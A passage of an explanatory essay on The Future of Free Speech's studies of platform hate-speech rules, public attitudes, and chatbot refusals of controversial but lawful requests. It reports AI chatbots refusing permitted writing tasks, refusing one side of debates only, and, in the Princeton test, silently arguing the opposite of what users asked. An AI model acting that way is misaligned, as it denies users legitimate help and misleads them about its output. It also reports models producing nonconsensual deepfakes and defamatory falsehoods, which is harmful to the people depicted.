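| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conspiracy theories about a group | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook's rules went through most of these stages. Its first terms, in 2004, had no hate-speech clause. In 2011 its community standards prohibited singling people out on any of nine grounds. By 2018 the company was sorting attacks into three tiers, from violent speech down to slurs and calls for exclusion. In 2020 it also prohibited harmful stereotypes and Holocaust denial, which Mark Zuckerberg had earlier said it should not ban. Facebook also loosened some of its rules. It narrowed "singling out" to "attacks"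 in 2012, and it exempted satire in 2021 after its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, overruled the removal of a meme about the Armenian genocide.

Every platform except Reddit widened its policy after first writing one, so the trend is real. The averages exaggerate it somewhat, because Twitter and Reddit adopted hate-speech rules late and started with long lists, which would raise the mean even if no other company changed its policy. A longer list also doesn't always make a rule broader. Facebook's 2009 terms banned "content that is hateful" and named no characteristics, so they would score low on this count even though they left moderators free to delete almost anything. Some of the added detail is an improvement under the three-part test, which requires clear rules, and Mchangama and colleagues count it among the platforms' efforts to align with human rights law.

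The cause of the growth is uncertain. The researchers suspected pressure from governments, advertisers and campaigners, but their study was descriptive and did not test this. The data do not suggest that NetzDG alone was responsible, since platforms widened their rules at different times, both before and after 2018.

Written rules also do not show what a company actually deletes. Alex Feerst, a consultant on content moderation, told Mchangama that companies publish the "menu" and occasionally a recipe, but never show how each kitchen cooks. *How harassment and hate speech policies have changed over time* (Dubois and Reepschlager, 2024), a separate study of Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, also describes the platforms' choices as often opaque and likely to change with little notice. *Scope Creep* therefore relies on individual cases to examine enforcement. Facebook suspended the writer Ijeoma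 Oluo after she posted screenshots of racist messages and death threats she had received, but took no action against the threats themselves. YouTube took down the channel of a history teacher, Scott Allsop, over archive footage of Nazi propaganda. Such cases show that rules against hate can silence its targets, but not how often this happens. Platforms can also remove too little. In 2018, Facebook missed accounts spreading propaganda against the Rohingya in Myanmar, which human rights groups blame for fuelling violence.

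### A treaty for states, applied to companies

Mchangama and colleagues compared these policies with Articles 19 and 20(2) of the ICCPR and concluded that the platforms go far beyond what the treaty requires them to prohibit. The obvious objection is that the treaty binds only states, which can imprison people, while a platform like Facebook can only remove a post or close an account.

The Future of Free Speech applies human rights standards to the platforms mainly because all those in the study except Reddit and Tumblr have publicly committed to such standards. These include the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which every business is expected to respect human rights. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that companies base their content rules on human rights law. He argued that a global platform cannot sensibly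 follow the law of any one country, and that a company applying international standards can better resist government demands for censorship. Meta's Oversight Board already cites the three-part test in its decisions.

This is enough to hold a company to its commitments, but it does not settle how strict the test should be. Article 20(2) sets a minimum that states must ban, so a company that bans more does not violate it. The upper limit comes from Article 19. The researchers are more tentative there, saying that the widening of platform rules "raises serious questions" about legality, legitimacy and necessity. On necessity, a company could reply that deleting a post is much milder than a criminal conviction and that the user can publish it elsewhere. That reply is weaker for a platform with billions of users than for a small forum.

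American law poses another problem, because companies have speech rights of their own. Texas and Florida passed laws barring large platforms from removing certain users or opinions, and industry groups challenged them under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but its majority treated a platform's selection of posts for its main feed as protected expression. A law that forced companies to adopt the ICCPR standard would conflict with the same principle. It would also fail because, as Mchangama and colleagues acknowledge, Article 20(2) covers some speech that the First Amendment protects. Their standard can therefore only be voluntary in the United States.

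Article 20(2) is also an awkward standard for Mchangama to use, since he had spent years describing it as a Soviet legacy with dangerously elastic wording. *Scope Creep* reads the article more narrowly, relying on the UN Human Rights Committee, which calls it "crafted narrowly", and on the Rabat Plan of Action, a 2012 UN document that tests speech by its context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of causing imminent harm. On that reading, the Covenant protects speakers better than most platforms do, and better than the European Court of Human Rights, which lets states punish insults and ridicule of a group.

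In one of the researchers' cases, Facebook removed a Latvian user's post that likened Russian soldiers in Ukraine to Nazis and quoted a wartime poem with the line "kill the fascist". The Oversight Board applied UN standards and found the removal wrong. The researchers think European standards would probably have supported the removal, because in 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that a journalist who called Russian forces in Chechnya maniacs and murderers had gone too far.

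Using Article 20(2) is defensible as a tactic, since nearly every government has accepted the Covenant and companies already cite it, but the old difficulty with the word "hostility" remains. The choice of treaty also matters. The UN convention on racial discrimination, which has 177 parties compared with the Covenant's 173, requires states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", though with "due regard" for free expression. A platform that bans statements of racial inferiority could cite that convention and also claim to follow human rights law.

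Mchangama and colleagues also propose that platforms let outside organisations build filters and each user pick one, which avoids choosing a single standard. Dave Willner, then head of trust and safety at OpenAI, had pointed out that under such schemes, filtering out the worst hate speech doesn't help its target, because the damage comes from other people who see it and act on it. The researchers would partly address this by making every filter exclude incitement as human rights law defines it, but that brings back the First Amendment problem.

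### What the public will tolerate

The organisation has also studied public support for free speech. In *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?*, Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2025) analysed surveys that YouGov and its partners carried out in 33 countries in October 2024, repeating an exercise from 2021. They built an index from eight questions. Three were about censorship of private speech, the media and the internet, and five were about whether people should be allowed to criticise the government, offend religion, offend minorities, support homosexual relationships, or insult the flag.

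Average support ranged from 54 to 88 percent. Norway ranked highest, followed by Denmark, Hungary, Sweden and Venezuela, and Jordan ranked lowest. Hungary and Venezuela can rank high because the index measures how much free speech people want rather than how much they have. Respondents may not have been fully candid. In the 2021 round, The Future of Free Speech found that people in many countries understate their tolerance for criticism of their own religion and exaggerate how much they value the right to criticise the government.

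The United States ranked ninth, and support for free speech there had fallen more since 2021 than in any other country except Japan and Israel. According to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*, support among Americans aged 18 to 34 fell by 20 percentage points for speech in favour of gay and transgender people, and by 14 points for statements that offend religious beliefs. In Reason, Mchangama wrote that America was losing its civil libertarian commitment just when free speech needed it most. He argued that the Trump administration was using its power against critics while the left increasingly equated speech with harm. Two surveys three years apart are weak evidence of such a broad change, but the drop among young Americans is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

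The 2024 round also asked about generative AI for the first time. The Future of Free Speech (2025) reports widespread scepticism about using AI to produce offensive content, especially deepfakes of politicians, and strong support for restrictions by both governments and technology companies. Larger shares wanted no regulation of social media, or were content to leave it to the companies, than said the same of AI. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 69 percent of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials, but 41 percent put protecting people from misinformation ahead of protecting free speech in politics, while 47 percent chose the opposite.

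These answers are uncomfortable for Mchangama's idea of elite panic, because with AI much of the demand for controls comes from the public.

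## From platform rules to chatbots: the work on generative AI

Mchangama had begun testing chatbots nine months before that survey. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) compared the rules of six chatbots with Article 19 of the ICCPR and then gave the chatbots controversial requests. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a lawyer who used to work at the OECD, is a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech. The two reused the criteria from *Scope Creep* to decide which rules concerned hate speech. They argued that AI companies chose "sanitized" models from the start, whereas platforms had tightened their rules gradually. They suspected that the companies had learned caution from the "techlash", the public backlash against technology firms after the 2016 American election.

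The six chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Inflection's Pi, Cohere's Coral and one from AI21 Labs. None of the companies clearly defined the misinformation or hate speech it banned, or explained what harm it wanted to prevent. Cohere's attempt to define misinformation covered "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama feared that such wording could be used to enforce an official version of events. They noted that Denmark made it a crime in 2019 to spread disinformation that helps a foreign state influence public opinion.

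Anthropic and Cohere listed the groups protected by their hate speech rules but left the lists open, and the other four gave no precise list. The two researchers concluded that chatbot rules were even broader than platform rules. The two studies cannot show how much broader, because counting protected groups, one of the measures in *Scope Creep*, does not capture the breadth of a ban on "hate" that names no groups.

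### The first test of chatbots

The prompts dealt with what the researchers call "soft" hate speech, meaning controversial speech that may hurt members of a group but isn't intended to harm and doesn't amount to incitement under international law. Ten prompts asked what arguments people make for a position, for example that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments. Another 18 asked for Facebook posts, in pairs that took opposite sides. The researchers gave each chatbot each of the 28 prompts once, on 8 and 10 January 2024. They discarded Coral's answers, which often supported the opposite of the request or made no sense.

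The other five chatbots met 59 percent of the requests on average. AI21's chatbot met 93 percent, ChatGPT 71 percent, Gemini and Pi 46 percent each, and Claude 36 percent. Claude's low score depends heavily on the mix of prompts. It met 10 of 28 requests, answering all ten for arguments and refusing all 18 for Facebook posts. With 18 argument prompts and ten posts, it would have scored 64 percent by responding the same way. A Claude user could still find out what opponents of abortion believe, but could not get help writing as one of them. That is a smaller loss than one might expect from the 36 percent score, because the user can still write the post unaided.

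The one-sided refusals are harder to defend. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments but would not write one against it, although 69 percent of Americans in a 2023 Gallup poll held roughly that view. The same four wrote against banning abortion but not for a ban. Three wrote that Covid-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory but refused to write that it had. Claude refused every post, so it was the only chatbot without a one-sided refusal.

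ChatGPT refused eight of the 28 prompts, but OpenAI's tool for checking whether text complies with its usage policies flagged only one, so written policy does not explain all the refusals. The researchers marked leniently. When they asked Pi for the arguments against transgender women competing, it wrote 55 words on them and 92 on why they were wrong, and the researchers still counted the request as met.

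Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call their evidence anecdotal. They admit that they used few prompts, covered only some of the companies, and could not tell which policy led to a refusal. They recommend that AI companies explicitly commit to freedom of expression and publish regular reviews of how their policies affect it.

### Lenny Bruce and the word processor

Also in February 2024, Mchangama and Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt, made the case to a wider public in Time. Google had just apologised for Gemini's refusal to generate images of white people, including historical figures. Mchangama and White used an example further from the culture war, the American comedian Lenny Bruce, who was convicted of obscenity in the 1960s for his routines about religion, race and sex and posthumously pardoned in 2003. ChatGPT and Gemini both called Bruce "groundbreaking", but neither would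 give an example of how he had pushed the boundaries of free speech. Gemini responded that his words could be "hurtful or even harmful" without careful framing.

The user wanted facts about a historical figure, so this refusal is harder to justify than a refusal to write a Facebook post. But the example is only one question put to two chatbots, and Mchangama and White concede that a search engine would find much of what chatbots filter out. They worried more that companies would build chatbots into search, email and word processing, and that a word processor would eventually stop its user from writing about a "harmful" topic.

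Mchangama developed the comparison in an interview, First Amendment Watch's *Vanderbilt’s Jacob Mchangama on the First Amendment Implications of Generative AI*. People can write disinformation in Word and send it through Gmail, he said, and most would find it creepy if Microsoft or Google stopped them. The analogy is incomplete because a chatbot also composes the text, and it can write a thousand versions of a false story for someone who could not have written one. His better argument is that chatbots should need fewer restrictions than social media, because a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked, and a platform can still apply its own rules if that person posts it. He would keep guardrails for narrow categories of serious harm, such as biological weapons. In Time, he and White also accepted limits on child pornography and on sexual images made without consent, even fake ones.

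### The 2025 rankings

In April 2025, Mchangama, Calvet-Bademunt and their colleague Isabelle Anzabi published a short update reporting that some models had become more open. In October, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) published a much larger report, *"That Violates My Policies"*, which ranks eight AI models and the laws of six jurisdictions. The Rising Tide Foundation and the Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation funded it, with support from Vanderbilt.

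The model ranking measures "free-speech culture", meaning a model's willingness to foster open dialogue and engage with diverse views. The researchers answered 27 questions about each model and its maker, and invited the companies to comment on the answers. A model could earn up to 66 points: 16 for its responses to prompts; 16 for the company's terms and policies; 10 for helping users, such as through AI literacy schemes or support for many languages; 8 for information about training and evaluation; 6 for commitment to free speech; 6 for transparency towards users; and 4 for openness, such as letting others download the model.

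For the prompt test, the researchers sent 64 prompts to each model, 512 in all, between 26 August and 10 September 2025. This time, 24 of the 64 prompts asked for arguments and 40 asked for Facebook posts. New topics included whether Taiwan is independent of China and whether barring Marine Le Pen from the French presidential election threatens democracy.

| Model | Overall score | Arguments given | Posts written | All prompts met | Company's result in January 2024 |
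|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 65.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 58.6% | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58.4% | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 57.9% | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 45.8% | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
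| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 31.5% | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

Grok 4 met every request but earned only 43 of the 66 points, because the prompts account for less than a quarter of the total. It scored 0 of 8 on training, where xAI disclosed very little, and 0 of 4 on openness. It lost 12 points in those two categories and the other 11 mainly on its terms and its support for users.

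Even so, xAI scored the highest of any company for terms and policies, with 11 points, although it was the only one with no rules on hate speech or disinformation. A company without such rules cannot lose points for making them vague. This is a strange result under the three-part test, since legality requires a restriction to be written down, and Grok's users would have no written rule to cite if the model began refusing their requests. The middle of the ranking is also fragile, because GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Llama finished within 1.6 points of one another, and different answers to one or two questions could reorder them.

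The decline in refusals is the more solid finding. Claude wrote none of the Facebook posts in 2024 and 58 percent of them in 2025. The 2024 test used free chatbots on the web, while the 2025 test used programming interfaces and, where a company sold subscriptions, the default model for paying users. The researchers repeated 12 prompts per model by hand in the ordinary chat window and found no significant difference in the results. In both years they accepted answers that met the request but added counterarguments, so a change in marking is unlikely to explain the improvement. Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs.

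The limitations are much the same as before. The researchers chose the topics by consensus, wrote the prompts in English, tried each prompt once and looked only at the first reply.

### The Princeton test

In a chapter of the same report, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University avoided the problem of hand-picked topics by sampling 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular in the United States. They had AI models turn the headlines into 264 opinion questions. For each question, they asked four models for a "yes" answer, a "no" answer and a social media post on each side, for a total of 1,056 responses per model. The models were Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's V3 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model than the one in the ranking.

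None of the four models refused a request, but Greene and Shapiro found "soft moderation", where a model writes something other than what the user asked for. When they asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22 percent of the time, Grok 6 percent and Gemini 3 percent. The lack of refusals is partly a matter of definition, because the 512-prompt test would have counted a reversed answer as a refusal.

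GPT-4o also did the marking, and it agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time. Reversal rates of a few percent could therefore be marking errors, though 22 percent is probably too high for that. Some reversals gave the user a sensible post but not the one requested, and the user may not notice the switch. DeepSeek, told to argue that event organisers should not always prioritise safety, warned that organisers who neglect it are "playing with fire". GPT-4o reversed four of five posts on free speech, defending it when told to attack it.

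Greene and Shapiro suspect that companies' design choices explain the differences, since large commercial models probably learn from similar data. Outsiders can't confirm this, because none of the eight developers in the main study disclosed its training data.

Companies have since replaced the models in these tests with newer ones. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, Meta's review body, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), which covered some of the most widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The board had asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments, among other things, and found them significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. It also found that when models advised against protesting, they often cited the safety and legal risks to protesters rather than any merit in the government. According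 to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the board could not determine the cause. Possible causes include biased training data and corporate caution about legal risk.

This complicates the encouraging results from 2025. A model can accept nine out of ten requests on average and still fail people living under the most repressive governments, and a single acceptance rate doesn't show that.

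### Pressure from governments

The report's other ranking covers laws and policies on AI-generated content. The United States came first with 93.8 percent, followed by the European Union (91.3), Brazil (85.8), South Korea (70.0), India (58.5) and China (12.0).

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) explain China's low score in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. The country's rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and in effect keep politically sensitive material out of the training data. They warn that Beijing's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 could spread this model abroad. Their evidence of censorship inside China is strong. Their evidence on exports is weaker than in Mchangama's earlier work on imitations of the German platform law, since they name no country that has copied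 China's AI rules.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama are nearly as worried about democracies. They think the EU's requirement that companies reduce "negative effects on society as a whole" is so vague that companies will block lawful political speech to be safe. A Colorado law exempts chatbots from a duty of care if their terms prohibit "discriminatory or harmful" content, but it does not define "harmful". That would give companies a legal reason to write the kind of rule that The Future of Free Speech marks down. President Trump's order against "woke AI" requires "ideological neutrality" from models the government buys. The two consider its working provisions largely reasonable but are alarmed by its rhetoric.

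They propose that governments should have no power to decide which viewpoints an AI system may express, and they want states to reject demands for "neutral" AI and protect contentious speech in line with the First Amendment. Two months earlier, the October report had called the First Amendment impractical as a global benchmark because it protects speech that many other democracies forbid. The two positions are compatible if the report sets a minimum standard for companies and the article sets an aim for governments, but the article does not explain how European states would get from one to the other. The article also criticizes Europe harshly, even though Europe scored only 2.5 points below the United States.

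A later edition of the EU chapter is more balanced. In its abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Calvet-Bademunt on AI and Free Expression in the EU* (2026), Calvet-Bademunt credits the EU's AI Act with protecting expression by banning the untargeted scraping of images for facial recognition. He still criticizes open-ended rules and Europe's record on hate speech.

Mchangama also objects to jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a company to change what speech it allows. In 2024, he and Calvet-Bademunt warned that vague policies leave AI companies exposed to such pressure because they have no firm standard to point to. In his essay *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights, Too* (2025), he describes how Google's model Gemma generated false, defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn. She told Google to "shut it down", and the next day the company disabled consumer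 access.

This is an awkward case for him. Defamation is one of the few kinds of speech that even American law leaves unprotected, and a senator may complain about lies told about her. The size of the response supports his argument, since consumers lost the whole model over some of its answers. FIRE points to a clearer example, in which Missouri pressured AI companies over ChatGPT's answers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* treats that dispute as an extension of the conservative campaign against social networks.

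Mchangama's European example is a warning from the Dutch data protection authority before the national elections of October 2025. The regulator called chatbots "unreliable and clearly biased" because their voting advice favoured parties on the far left and far right. In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) compare the warning with Trump's attacks, which many Europeans deplore. The comparison is fair insofar as both cases involve officials judging political bias. But a public warning that a tool gives bad advice is also counter-speech, the remedy Mchangama recommends for disinformation. It becomes jawboning only if the companies have reason to fear what the regulator will do next.

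Pressure can also make companies more permissive. Meta loosened its moderation rules in January 2025, and when a reporter asked Trump whether his threats had caused the change, he replied, "Probably." The chatbots became more open during the same period. Better engineering and user complaints may explain that, but some of the progress in the rankings could come from the kind of pressure Mchangama opposes.

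### The case for liability

Much of the demand for stricter control comes from cases that have little to do with political opinion. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a teenager killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground and was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the words were speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive them. The case later settled, leaving the constitutional question open.

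In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies accountable for such harms. TechFreedom fears that a government with power over chatbots' output would use it to rewrite history and slant accounts of current events. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also lean towards protecting that output, citing scholars who base the protection on the listener's right to information. They would limit regulation to "real, direct, and imminent harms".

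A lawsuit over a death can meet that standard without giving the state any say over political views. But it also exposes a gap in Mchangama's reasoning. He argues that chatbots need fewer limits than platforms because the conversation is private, but for a lonely teenager the danger lies in that private conversation, which no platform moderator will see. He told First Amendment Watch that he had no great answer on liability for defamation, though he thought it mattered whether a chatbot repeated a falsehood to everyone or made it up once. He added that users should stay sceptical and not treat AI systems as "truth machines", which is reasonable advice for adults looking up facts but does little for a child attached to a fictional character.

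In *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact objects to calling every restriction censorship. Grok, which came first in Mchangama's 2025 ranking, also produced sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent, which Full Fact treats as entirely a matter of public safety. Mchangama had already accepted, in *Time*, a ban on such images, so he and Full Fact disagree less than it seems. But his ranking tested only text, and a high score for free-speech culture is no evidence that a model is safe.

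Manipulation is a harder problem for him because it concerns lawful political speech. In December 2025, Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein talked to Mchangama and Shapiro about its tension with free expression on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast. In *Transparency is Censorship*, DiResta cites two papers which found that short conversations with AI agents measurably shifted people's political views, especially when the chatbots used factual, evidence-heavy arguments. If so, answers that reach one person at a time can still affect an election when millions of people ask. This weakens the argument from privacy but makes the Princeton finding more important. A chatbot that argues the opposite of what its user requested, without saying so, restricts that user's expression and may also change their mind.
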